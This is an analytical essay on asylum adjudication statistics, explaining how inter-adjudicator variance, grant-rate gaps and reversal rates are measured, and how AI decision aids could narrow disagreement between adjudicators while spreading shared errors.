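# Inter-adjudicator variance and reversal rates as tests of AI decision aids

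## What is being measured, and why would an AI aid change it?

Asylum is the protection a state gives to people who would face persecution if they went home. An adjudicator, the official or judge who decides a claim, has to work out whether the applicant is such a person, usually with little to go on beyond what the applicant says. Researchers often use two statistics to judge how well an asylum system does this. The first, inter-adjudicator variance, is the variance of true grant rates among adjudicators who receive comparable cases. An adjudicator's grant rate is the share of their decided claims that succeed. A wide spread of grant rates suggests that luck plays a part in who gets protection. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag concluded in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that outcomes in the United States depend in large measure on which official decides. The second statistic, the reversal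 rate, is the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body overturns. A high reversal rate suggests that many first decisions were wrong.

Governments are now giving adjudicators AI decision aids, partly to make decisions faster and more consistent. These aids are software that summarises, searches, scores, recommends or drafts for a person who still makes the decision. In its migration strategy of January 2026, the European Commission promises tools to improve "the quality, consistency and timeliness of decision making" (quoted in the European Student Think Tank's *Automating Asylum*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence in asylum procedures in the EU* (Dumbrava, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service, describes applications meant to produce "fairer and more consistent" decisions. Both phrases pair accuracy with agreement. The two sometimes improve together, but adjudicators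 can also come to agree because they have started making the same mistakes. The spread between their decisions then narrows while the decisions get no better, or get worse.

### How a claim is decided and appealed

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?* (Liontou, 2025) explains that authorities in the European Union register the application, interview the applicant, assess the evidence and issue a decision. The interview matters most. The applicant describes what happened and what they fear, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The adjudicator then compares this account with country information, reports on who is in danger where, and from whom.

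The adjudicator must then assess credibility, which means deciding whether to believe the applicant. Documents and witnesses are scarce, so testimony carries unusual weight. Hertz, Hamilton Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen (*What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination*, Verfassungsblog, 2025) add that adjudicators lack clear and binding standards for assessing it. EU law reduces these difficulties a little. The applicant and the authority share the burden of proof, and an applicant without hard evidence can be given the benefit of the doubt. An adjudicator who refuses a claim must give written reasons, so that the applicant can challenge them before a court or tribunal.

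The route a claim takes differs by country. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) examines each of Canada's three levels: a first decision, an appeal to the Refugee Appeal Division, and judicial review in the Federal Court. In the United States, *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) distinguishes "affirmative" claims, which go to an asylum officer, from "defensive" claims, which are made before an immigration judge. The Board of Immigration Appeals sits above the immigration judges, and its decisions bind them unless the Attorney General or a federal court overrules it.

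A US rule of July 2026 lets asylum officers skip the interview for some claims and refer them straight to immigration court on the written application alone, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026) records. The government expects more than 132,000 such referrals a year, and a judge may then deny the claim without a hearing. Four legal services organisations have sued to stop the rule. British appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision making*, so a reversal rate reflects decisions made a year or so earlier, possibly before an aid was introduced.

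### Where the software comes in

Scoring tools can be used early in a case. Germany's asylum office has used dialect-recognition software since 2017, first on Arabic dialects and later on Dari, Farsi and Pashto. The software estimates where a speaker comes from, and the adjudicator can weigh that estimate against the nationality the applicant claims, so it already affects the assessment of credibility. A draft text before the Council of Europe's Assembly would prohibit automated credibility assessment altogether.

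The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two British tools. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other answers adjudicators' questions about country policy by finding and summarising official notes. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The search tool has been in general use since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants both suspended. Regardless of its politics, the group is right that both tools can leave out or reframe a fact that bears on the decision, because they write new text.

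Search can also run over old cases. Dutch caseworkers use a "case matcher" that looks through past files for applications on similar grounds. Liontou reports that it is supposed to make decisions easier and more consistent, but also passes on a worry that adjudicators will suspect applicants with similar stories of lying. (Two people fleeing the same militia might well tell similar stories.)

An aid can also help with drafting, near the end of the process. Adensamer and Jung, in Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025), found the Austrian authority using commercial systems such as Perplexity and Copilot in its country research, including to draft translations and edit documents. An aid could also recommend an outcome, or at least predict one. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris, in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee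 claims* (2020), imagined a system that gives the adjudicator a prediction and its uncertainty but leaves the decision to them.

Some proposed tools look at how adjudicators decide rather than at the claim itself. *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* (Welfens, Flesch and Quante, 2026) describes a bill that would have AI analyse completed cases for patterns in officials' decisions, which the government justifies partly by inconsistent practice across offices. Hertz and colleagues suggested in Verfassungsblog that software might alert adjudicators whose decisions stray far from the average, for instance after several refusals in a row. Such alerts could prompt a useful second look, but they could also teach adjudicators to stay near the average without improving their judgement.

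A summary or search tool could change the spread by influencing which facts adjudicators notice. Without one, two adjudicators who read the same long transcript notice different things. One might remember the arrest, and the other the inconsistent date. If both start with the same one-page summary, they start with the same selection of facts. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, the British minister Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding. That requirement doesn't establish how closely they read a transcript after reading its summary.

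Shared error occurs when a common cause leads several adjudicators to decide the same case wrongly, or leads to wrong decisions across a whole class of cases. The first kind rarely arises in ordinary practice because only one adjudicator decides each first claim. The second could arise if, for example, the search tool keeps missing a passage about the treatment of one minority. Every adjudicator who relies on the tool may then wrongly refuse members of that minority.

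The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights lists twelve member states as the more advanced in testing or using such tools, but its *Use of artificial intelligence in asylum and immigration procedures* says that knowledge of what states are doing is limited. The agency's report is due in 2027.

### Bias and noise

The vocabulary for separating agreement from accuracy comes from *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. An extract from the book, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describes teams at a shooting arcade. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye, while another's are systematically off target. Bias is the average error, here the distance from the bull's-eye to the centre of a team's shots. Noise is the variability of the errors, here how far the shots scatter around their own centre.

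The two combine in a simple identity, which Kahneman called "completely trivial" and extremely important in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is a standard deviation, so noise² is a variance. Suppose five adjudicators estimate the chance, in per cent, that an applicant would suffer persecution on return, and the correct figure is 30. They then start using an AI aid, and their estimates move closer together. The table shows two possible results.

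| | Five estimates | Bias | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| After a slightly misleading aid | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | −10 | 2 | 102 |
| After a badly misleading aid | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | −20 | 2 | 402 |

Noise variance falls by 99 per cent in both cases, but total error halves with the slightly misleading aid and doubles with the other. By this measure the slightly misleading aid is still worth having, because the noise it removes contributed more error than the bias it introduces.

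The identity also works for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 60 per cent of adjudicators would grant a claim that ought to succeed. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average decision is 0.6, so the bias is −0.4 and its square is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Their sum, 0.40, is the share of adjudicators who get the claim wrong. An aid that persuades everyone to refuse would reduce the variance to zero but raise the error rate to 100 per cent.

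strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives examples of three kinds of noise. Some judges sentence bank robbers more severely than others do on average, which is level noise, or a difference in leniency. Inter-adjudicator variance measures this kind. Insurance underwriters price the same policy differently, which is pattern noise. A radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, which is occasion noise. Asylum grant rates can hide pattern noise. Two adjudicators might each grant half their claims, with one tending to believe religious converts and doubt political activists and the other doing the reverse. They would show no difference in leniency, even though they disagree a great deal about which claims should succeed.

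In the book, total noise² equals level noise² plus pattern noise², and pattern noise² splits into a stable part and an occasion part. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, accept the arithmetic but object to the name. They see what the book calls stable pattern noise as a person's judgement policy, which comes from goals, values, training and experience, and they argue that differences in policy often reflect "honest differences of opinion". This objection has some force in refugee law, where adjudicators may read an unsettled legal test differently for respectable reasons, and an aid that removes those differences settles a legal question without anyone arguing it.

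An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers, by giving the same file to several people who decide it separately and seeing how far their decisions differ. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit; in asylum it would be duplicate adjudication. When an insurance company tried it, executives expected about 10 per cent variability between underwriters and found about 55 per cent. Measuring bias is harder because it requires knowing the right answers, to see how far the average decision is from them.

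### Two offices

Suppose two asylum offices, North and South, have ten adjudicators each, and all twenty separately decide the same hundred files. Fifty of the applicants deserve protection, but the adjudicators don't know which. At first, each adjudicator gets twenty files wrong, with ten wrongful refusals and ten wrongful grants, and each person's errors are independent of the others'.

Both offices then adopt an aid. North's is good, and each adjudicator's errors drop to five, still scattered across the files. South's recommends the wrong decision on twenty files, ten deserving and ten not. South's adjudicators follow those wrong recommendations 95 per cent of the time, and they err on the other eighty files 5 per cent of the time.

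| Average per hundred files | Both offices before | North after | South after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on which two adjudicators disagree | 32 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claims each adjudicator grants | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions by each adjudicator | 20 | 5 | 23 |

Both offices look equally good on the first two rows alone. But South has homogenised error, meaning that its adjudicators disagree less while their shared error has grown. Its average grant rate doesn't reveal this, because the new wrongful refusals and wrongful grants cancel out. Everyone in this example is equally lenient, so inter-adjudicator variance is zero throughout. Adding a few strict and lenient adjudicators whom the aid pulls towards the middle would make both offices look even better, without distinguishing them. Appeals might distinguish them, depending on who appeals and whether the appeal body relies on the same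 aid.

The case for aids rests on the hope that real offices resemble North, which is a reasonable hope. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI assistance could improve both accuracy and consistency in high-volume adjudication, and that concentrating decisions in one or a few systems would allow more rigorous evaluation and correction than a human workforce does. Fixing one faulty tool is easier than changing the faulty habits of ten adjudicators, but someone has to notice the fault first, and faults are unusually hard to notice in asylum cases.

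### Why no record holds the right answers

No real asylum office has the third row of that table. An adjudicator predicts what would happen to a person in another country. If the claim succeeds, the person stays, and nobody finds out what would have happened. If it fails and the person goes back, authorities rarely track what happens to them, and those who are harmed have difficulty reporting it.

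Even perfect tracking of returnees would not show whether each refusal was correct, because refugee status depends on risk, and the required probability is low. Someone who faced a one-in-four chance of torture and escaped it may still have deserved protection. In principle, one could check whether a large group of returnees suffered more harm than the refusals implied, but that would test the adjudicators' estimates overall, not individual decisions.

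Official files contain other people's judgements, such as internal quality checks and appeal decisions, which are made later and sometimes under different rules. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) had the reasons and outcomes for 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions, but they still had to compare their machine-learning methods with one another because there was no ground truth. They also warn against reading every disparity as unfairness, since similar-looking claims can differ in legally relevant ways. A model trained on such outcomes has the same problem, because it learns to predict what adjudicators did, including their mistakes.

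Medicine has plenty of noise, but it also has "an objective criterion of truth", as Kahneman remarked in a passage that Slaw's *“Noise” and Decision-Making* quotes. A biopsy can show that ten radiologists who agreed about a scan were all wrong. No comparable test exists for an asylum claim as a whole, though parts of the work can be checked. A reviewer can compare a summary with the transcript and find that it omits an arrest, or open the country report and see that the search tool misquoted it. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the omitted arrest would have changed the decision.

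## How much do asylum outcomes depend on who decides?

Researchers can compare adjudicators with one another without knowing the correct decision in each case, as long as the adjudicators hear similar cases. Random assignment is the best way to ensure this. If an office assigns claims at random, every adjudicator who decides enough of them should get roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, even in ways that no database records. A large gap between two adjudicators' grant rates must then come from the adjudicators rather than the applicants.

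### Officers and judges in the same building

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to an unusually large set of American records: 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals. An officer who mostly sees Ethiopians will grant more claims than one who mostly sees Salvadorans, so the study concentrated on countries with many claims and a national grant rate of at least 30 per cent. Where there were enough cases, it compared adjudicators in the same office on claims from a single nationality.

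Clerks in the regional asylum offices assign cases to officers at random. Even so, officers' grant rates for Chinese claims in one office ranged from 0 to 68 per cent, and one officer decided 273 such claims without granting any. In another office the average for Chinese claims was 72 per cent, and only 3 of 42 officers were outliers. The study counts an officer as an outlier if their grant rate is more than 50 per cent above or below the office average, which makes it easier to be an outlier in an office with a low average. The first office averaged 15 per cent, so an officer who granted 23 per cent of claims was an outlier. In the second office, no officer could be an outlier on the high side, because a rate 50 per cent above the average would exceed 100 per cent. But the office average doesn't fully explain how many officers are outliers. Across all the selected countries, two offices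 averaged 35 and 38 per cent, yet 6 per cent of officers were outliers in one and 35 per cent in the other.

The office that was so consistent about China varied widely on India, with officers granting between 3 and 88 per cent of Indian claims. Of its 39 officers, 15 were outliers, compared with about one in eleven when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues pooled all the selected countries. The researchers suspected that officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud among Indian applicants. This looks like pattern disagreement (pattern noise, in Kahneman's terms), which was largely invisible in the office's overall grant rates.

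The gaps between immigration judges were at least as wide. The table compares judges in the four largest courts who had each decided at least 50 claims by applicants of the nationality shown.

| Court and nationality | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
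| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |

The two Los Angeles judges had decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims, so chance differences between their cases can't plausibly explain the gap. The courts assigned cases mostly at random, but administrators sometimes moved cases by hand to even out workloads, and returning cases usually went back to the judge who first had them. Some judges also joined or retired partway through the period, so they heard claims from different years. These departures from random assignment might explain a gap of a few points, but they are very unlikely to explain a gap of 91 points.

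Ramji-Nogales and colleagues avoided calling the outliers wrong. They pointed out that a judge with a very high grant rate could be deciding fairly while many strict judges pulled the court's average down.

### Which judges grant more

The same study linked grant rates to judges' published biographies, using 66,443 claims that had first gone to an asylum officer. Female judges granted 53.8 per cent of claims and male judges 37.3 per cent. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2 per cent, while those with eleven or more years there granted 31.3 per cent. Judges who had worked for non-profit organisations granted 55.4 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for all other judges. Male judges had more enforcement experience than female judges, but the gap remained in regressions that controlled for work experience.

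These findings are weaker than those on gaps within courts, because even if cases are assigned to judges at random, who becomes a judge and where they sit are not random. The averages also pool courts with different caseloads. The gender difference did not appear among asylum officers, where men granted asylum slightly more often than women (44 and 41 per cent). The largest difference was between applicants with a lawyer, who won 45.6 per cent of the time, and those without one, who won 16.3 per cent of the time, although lawyers may avoid weak cases.

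The data on appeals were less informative about individual adjudicators. The Board of Immigration Appeals kept no statistics on how each member decided, but its decisions became much less favourable to applicants after the government replaced most three-member panels with single members and cut the Board's size. Applicants won 37 per cent of appeals in 2001 and 11 per cent in 2005. In the federal courts, the circuit covering Virginia and Maryland sent back 1.9 per cent of applicants' cases, while the one covering Illinois sent back 36.1 per cent. Cases aren't randomly assigned to circuits, because an applicant's residence determines the circuit. However, the immigration courts beneath those two circuits had similar grant rates, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to differences between the cases.

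*Inconsistency in asylum appeal adjudication* (Gill, Rotter and colleagues, 2015) examined an earlier stage, the conduct of the hearing, through a survey of 240 appeal hearings in London, Birmingham and Newport. The researchers recorded whether judges followed 14 recommended procedures, such as explaining the purpose of the hearing and telling appellants to speak up if they didn't understand. Judges followed them 55 per cent of the time overall. Practice was nearly uniform on some procedures and divided on others. While 98 per cent of judges checked that the appellant and interpreter understood each other, 61 per cent explained what the hearing was for and only 35 per cent stated that they were independent of the Home Office.

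Female judges followed several of these procedures more often than male judges, and women sat in 49 per cent of the observed hearings in Birmingham but only 19 per cent in Newport. In Newport, 25 per cent of appellants had no legal representative, compared with 6 per cent in London. Appeals go to the centre nearest the appellant's home, so assignment to centres wasn't random, and the cases may have differed in ways that affected how judges ran the hearings. Gill and colleagues didn't report grant rates by judge, so their figures don't measure how often a different judge would have reached a different result. The figures do suggest that differences between judges can affect an appeal before any evidence is weighed, because a confused appellant may leave out something that a better-informed one would have said.

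### Two decades of judge-by-judge figures

The longest record of American judges' asylum decisions comes from TRAC, a research organisation that obtains court data through freedom of information requests. Like *Refugee Roulette*, TRAC relies on cases being randomly assigned to judges within a court. In 2016, its *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* gave the example of a typical applicant whose chance of asylum might be 15 per cent before one judge and 71 per cent before another.

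The two judges in that example are hypothetical and illustrate the size of a gap. TRAC ranked courts by the difference between the highest and lowest denial rates among their judges, and found that the median asylum case was in New York, where the difference was 56.8 percentage points. Judges there granted asylum in between 41 and 98 per cent of cases, so even the strictest granted it far more often than the 15 per cent in the example.

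Newark had the widest gap, with grant rates from 1.4 to 84.3 per cent among six judges. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* lists the rates for Newark's six judges the next year: 1, 30, 64, 80, 87 and 89 per cent. Without the strictest judge, the range would have been 59 points instead of 88, so one person accounted for about a third of it, but the other five still differed widely.

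The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least generous judges at each of three courts over a longer period. The first column comes from TRAC's *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* (2007), and the last from its *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024).

| Court | 2007 report | 2008–2010 | 2011–2016 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
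| New York | 82.1 | 63.7 | 56.8 | 89.4 |
| San Francisco | 60.2 | 60.1 | 82.4 | 90.3 |
| Miami | 75.8 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.0 |

In 2006 the Attorney General ordered a review of the disparities, and the courts introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. Gaps narrowed for a while, then widened by an average of 27 per cent across the 16 courts that TRAC tracked into 2016. TRAC suspected that pressure to decide cases faster was the cause but couldn't establish that. Some of the later widening is probably due to growth in the number of judges, because a larger group is more likely to include someone extreme. New York went from 36 judges in the first column to 79 in the last. Miami's narrow gap isn't obviously good news, since even its most generous judge in 2019–2024 denied 68.5 per cent of claims.

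In 2008, Congress's audit office, the GAO, controlled statistically for recorded differences between cases. In 14 of 19 courts, applicants who had come through the asylum offices were still at least four times as likely to win asylum before the most generous judge as before the strictest. Court databases don't record the strength of each person's evidence, and the GAO acknowledged in a 2016 study that unmeasured merits might explain some of the variation it found. Random assignment of cases to judges deals with that problem better where it actually happens, but TRAC warns that it happens less than it used to because courts increasingly give some judges specialised caseloads.

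Another check is to compare the same judge's decisions in different courts. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* identified 61 judges who had served on more than one court between 2016 and 2021. One denied just under 14 per cent of claims in San Francisco and nearly 95 per cent in Cleveland. Another denied 27 per cent at New York's main court and 82 per cent at the city's court for detained people. A judge's denial rate clearly isn't fixed, but these were exceptional cases. The median difference in denial rates between a judge's courts was only about 9 percentage points. Either most judges kept much the same approach when they moved, or they tended to move between courts with similar cases. Because judges aren't assigned to courts at random, the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

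### A number for politics

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* is an attempt to measure the influence of judges and politics together, using nearly six million immigration court proceedings. Cases count as similar if they share a nationality, a court and a five-year period. A judge's consistency score is the average share of similar cases before other judges that ended the same way. A decision's partisanship score is the share of similar cases from a different political climate that ended differently. A different political climate means a president of the other party or a state that had voted the other way.

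According to the abstract, these two scores explain 58.54 per cent of the variability in decisions. The list of contributions attributes that percentage to partisanship alone, and the results section gives 58.2 per cent for both scores together. The figure measures how well a statistical model could predict decisions from the scores, but the researchers had calculated the scores from those same decisions, a problem they acknowledge and call leakage.

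The partisanship score can predict decisions even when politics has no effect. Suppose judges grant 10 per cent of a group of similar claims under presidents of either party. Each refusal gets a score of 0.1, because a tenth of the comparison cases went the other way, and each grant gets 0.9. The decision can then be read from the score, so the model will appear to explain nearly everything. The 58.54 per cent therefore can't support the abstract's conclusion that outcomes depend mostly on politics and the judge rather than on the merits, especially since the data contained no information about the merits.

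It is also unclear how many of the proceedings were asylum decisions in the usual sense. The dataset has 296,485 proceedings for 2005, whereas Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted 30,903 asylum decisions on the merits by immigration judges in that fiscal year. Judges with lower grant rates had higher consistency scores, with a correlation of about −0.82 between the two measures. When nearly all judges refuse nearly all claims, a judge can agree with colleagues just by refusing.

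### When the whole bench becomes stricter

That possibility became much more real in 2025 and 2026. American grant rates have always fluctuated. Counting only grants and denials, the rate was 48 per cent in 2015, 26 per cent in 2020 and 46 per cent in 2022, calculated from *Asylum Decisions*, the official figures published by EOIR, the agency that runs the immigration courts. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reported a fall from 38.2 per cent in August 2024 to 19.2 per cent a year later. The decline began under President Biden and showed no clear break when President Trump took office.

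TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that by June 2026 judges were granting 5.5 per cent of asylum claims and denying 94.1 per cent. Many of the judges were also new. Over two fiscal years, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to 38 per cent of those employed at the end of 2024. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 had served before Trump's second term. EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026) lists 312 permanent judges hired that year, up from 14 the year before.

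New judges explain only part of the rise in denial rates. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021–2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The average increase was 33 percentage points and the median 28. However, these judges' cases weren't randomly assigned between the two years, and the law, government policy and the mix of nationalities could all have changed. The 130 judges had also kept their jobs, so they may not represent everyone who was on the bench in 2021. Still, some common influence other than shared software moved many judges' decisions in the same direction.

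It is harder to say whether judges on the same court now differ less. Two judges who each granted 38 per cent of claims at random would disagree on 47 per cent of them, but at 5.5 per cent they would disagree on only 10 per cent, so some narrowing would be unsurprising. TRAC found gaps of about 90 percentage points between judges in San Francisco and New York in the six years to August 2025, but those years include the earlier period when judges granted more claims.

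The 2026 judge table doesn't settle the question, because it also pools six years of decisions. TRAC's *Judge Kiera Parikh* (2026) covers a Houston judge who started in March 2026 and denied 98.7 per cent of 152 claims. It compares that with a national denial rate of 62.9 per cent for 2021–2026, but much of the difference may reflect when the judge was appointed. The 2026 edition also includes only judges with at least 25 decisions in the latest year, which excludes those who left earlier and makes its ranges hard to compare with those in previous editions. A fair test would compare judges on the same court using only their 2026 decisions, which is possible because the individual reports give yearly rates.

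Estimates of how much asylum outcomes vary between courts may depend heavily on the measure used. According to Vasquez Law's *US Immigration Court Asylum Decision Statistics*, a law firm's compilation of released court data, San Francisco's grant rate fell from 84.9 per cent in fiscal 2024 to 31.1 per cent in the year to May 2026, while Miami's fell from 20.9 to 2.8 per cent. The gap between the two courts shrank from 64 percentage points to 28, but San Francisco's rate rose from four times Miami's to eleven times.

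## What does a spread in grant rates show, and what does it hide?

While the gaps that TRAC publishes depend on the two most extreme judges on a court, inter-adjudicator variance uses every adjudicator. It measures how much their true grant rates vary, meaning the rates they would settle at over a very large number of comparable cases. An analyst can't observe those rates directly and has to estimate their variance from a limited number of decisions, where some of the variation is due to chance.

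### From raw grant rates to an estimate

The analyst starts with claims that any of the adjudicators could have received. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014), used 2,593 claims from one New York court in 2003, all from Chinese applicants whose claims had first gone to an asylum officer. Where such groups are too small, an analyst can subtract each group's average grant rate from its adjudicators' rates and pool the differences.

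Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, compared the judge first assigned to a claim only with judges due to sit on the day of the applicant's first hearing, because some judges joined or retired partway through the period.

The next step is to test whether cases were assigned to judges at random. If they were, characteristics fixed beforehand, such as nationality, should not predict which judge an applicant gets. Fischman's test on the New York claims gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning random assignment would produce an imbalance at least that large about 6 per cent of the time. He suspected that some judges had worked more at certain times of year, when the mix of nationalities was different. Such a test can only detect sorting on characteristics that the records contain.

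Events after assignment need different treatment, because the judge may have caused them. Applicants in New York were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they drew a strict judge. Excluding those claims from the data would make strict judges look more generous than they are, so Fischman counted them as not granted. Similarly, Auerbach and Sobel didn't adjust for whether an applicant had a lawyer, because in more than a tenth of their cases this was still unsettled after the first hearing, and the judge may have influenced it.

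Finally, the analyst subtracts the variation expected from chance. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) point out in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that even if every judge had the same true average, their averages over a finite number of cases would differ, so measured disparity would be above zero when the real disparity was zero.

Suppose an office has 20 adjudicators who each decide 50 claims. Their grant rates average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

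- Observed variance: 0.12² = 0.0144
- Variance expected from luck: (0.40 × 0.60) / 50 = 0.24 / 50 = 0.0048
- Estimated true variance: 0.0144 − 0.0048 = 0.0096
- Estimated true standard deviation: √0.0096, or about 0.10

Chance accounts for a third of the observed variance. If all 20 adjudicators had a true grant rate of 40 per cent, the standard deviation of their observed grant rates would still be about 7 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest would average about 26 points.

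The estimate of 0.10 is also rough. With only 20 adjudicators, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.16. If the office introduced an AI aid and the estimate fell to 0.07, chance could easily explain the change. Anderson and colleagues warn that differences between judges can be statistically significant before a reform and insignificant afterwards just because the second period has fewer cases, so the analyst has to test whether the change itself is significant. They also compared the same judges in both periods, so that judges joining or leaving couldn't produce the result.

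### How often would two adjudicators disagree?

Applicants care whether a different adjudicator would have decided their claim differently, and even a perfect estimate of the spread doesn't show this. Fischman calls this inconsistency and defines it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. He separates it from indeterminacy, the share of cases in which the law doesn't require a particular result, and from error, the share in which the decision conflicts with the result the law requires. In asylum cases, all three have to cover findings of fact, such as whether the applicant is telling the truth, as well as points of law.

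Inconsistency sounds easy to measure, but ordinary records only limit it to a range. Suppose one adjudicator would grant a share p of a pile of claims and another would grant a share q of the same pile. Call the share that both would grant b. The first alone would grant p − b and the second alone q − b, so they disagree on

p + q − 2b

of the claims. The records give estimates of p and q, but they say nothing about b, because only one adjudicator decides each claim. There are limits on b, though. It can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, so disagreement is at least the difference between them. It also can't be negative, so disagreement is at most p + q. If p and q add up to more than 1, some of the grants have to overlap, and the maximum becomes 2 − p − q. Putting these together:

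|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

The table applies the formula to TRAC's example of a typical applicant, to two adjudicators who each grant 30 per cent, and to two real courts from TRAC's 2016 figures. For Tacoma, which had three judges, the table uses the strictest and the most generous. The middle column shows how often the two adjudicators would disagree if they decided independently and at random, each at their own grant rate.

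| Grant rates | Least possible disagreement | If decisions were unrelated | Most possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 71% (TRAC's example) | 56% | 65% | 86% |
| 30% and 30% | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 26.8% and 28.7% (Tacoma) | 1.9% | 40% | 55.5% |
| 3.7% and 4.2% (Lumpkin) | 0.5% | 7.6% | 7.9% |

The wide gap between the first pair shows that they would decide most claims differently, but a narrow gap shows much less. TRAC accurately described the judges in Tacoma and eleven other courts as closely aligned in their grant and denial rates, but the two Tacoma judges could have disagreed about more than half of their claims.

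The US Supreme Court gives some idea of where in the range the actual rate of disagreement might lie, because its justices vote on the same cases. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Those rates alone would allow them to disagree in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases. Fischman reports that they disagreed in 41 per cent, fairly close to the minimum. But those two justices differed along familiar political lines, and asylum adjudicators may differ in less orderly ways.

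Auerbach and Sobel narrow the range by assuming that two judges would decide independently of each other, and that any unrecorded evidence that makes one more likely to grant also makes the other more likely to. Disagreement then can't exceed the values in the middle column of the table. The assumption is reasonable for evidence like a strong medical report. It fails if one adjudicator tends to believe religious converts and the other political activists, and the records don't show which kind of claim each applicant made. The assumption therefore rules out much of the pattern disagreement that grant rates hide.

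Auerbach and Sobel applied their method to claims filed between 2007 and 2014 that had come through the asylum offices. They found limited disparity and "substantial potential agreement", and concluded that *Refugee Roulette* and the GAO had exaggerated the problem. They are right that those studies inferred disagreement from gaps in grant rates, and that the most extreme pair of judges on a court isn't typical. But if two judges received comparable cases, the gap between their grant rates is the smallest share of cases they would decide differently, so the objection has less force when the gap is very large.

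Two of the researchers' choices probably understate how much judges differ on the merits. They credited each outcome to the first judge, although a different judge presided at the end of 28.7 per cent of cases. They also counted every outcome except a grant as "not granted", although only 10.3 per cent of claims ended in a denial and about 60 per cent were abandoned, withdrawn or closed in some other way. There are good reasons for both choices, including the one about strict judges and withdrawn claims, but the results describe how cases end more than how judges assess them.

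Several of the same objections don't apply to Fischman's New York figures, which exclude claims first made in court, count withdrawn claims as not granted, and average over pairs of judges instead of comparing only the extremes. The judges' grant rates were spread fairly evenly between 2 and 89 per cent, and two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent of claims. Even the minimum is a lot of disagreement, but the figures cover only one nationality in one court in one year.

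### The same files for fifty judges

Duplicate adjudication can reveal disagreement that grant rates miss. In the classic example, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical case reports to 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, who returned the sentences they would have imposed. The judges received 30 reports over six weeks, and the researchers chose the first 20 to represent the courts' ordinary work.

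In one extortion case the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges didn't all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. In 12 of those cases they still disagreed after the researchers set aside the sentences at either extreme, so a single eccentric judge doesn't explain the disagreement there.

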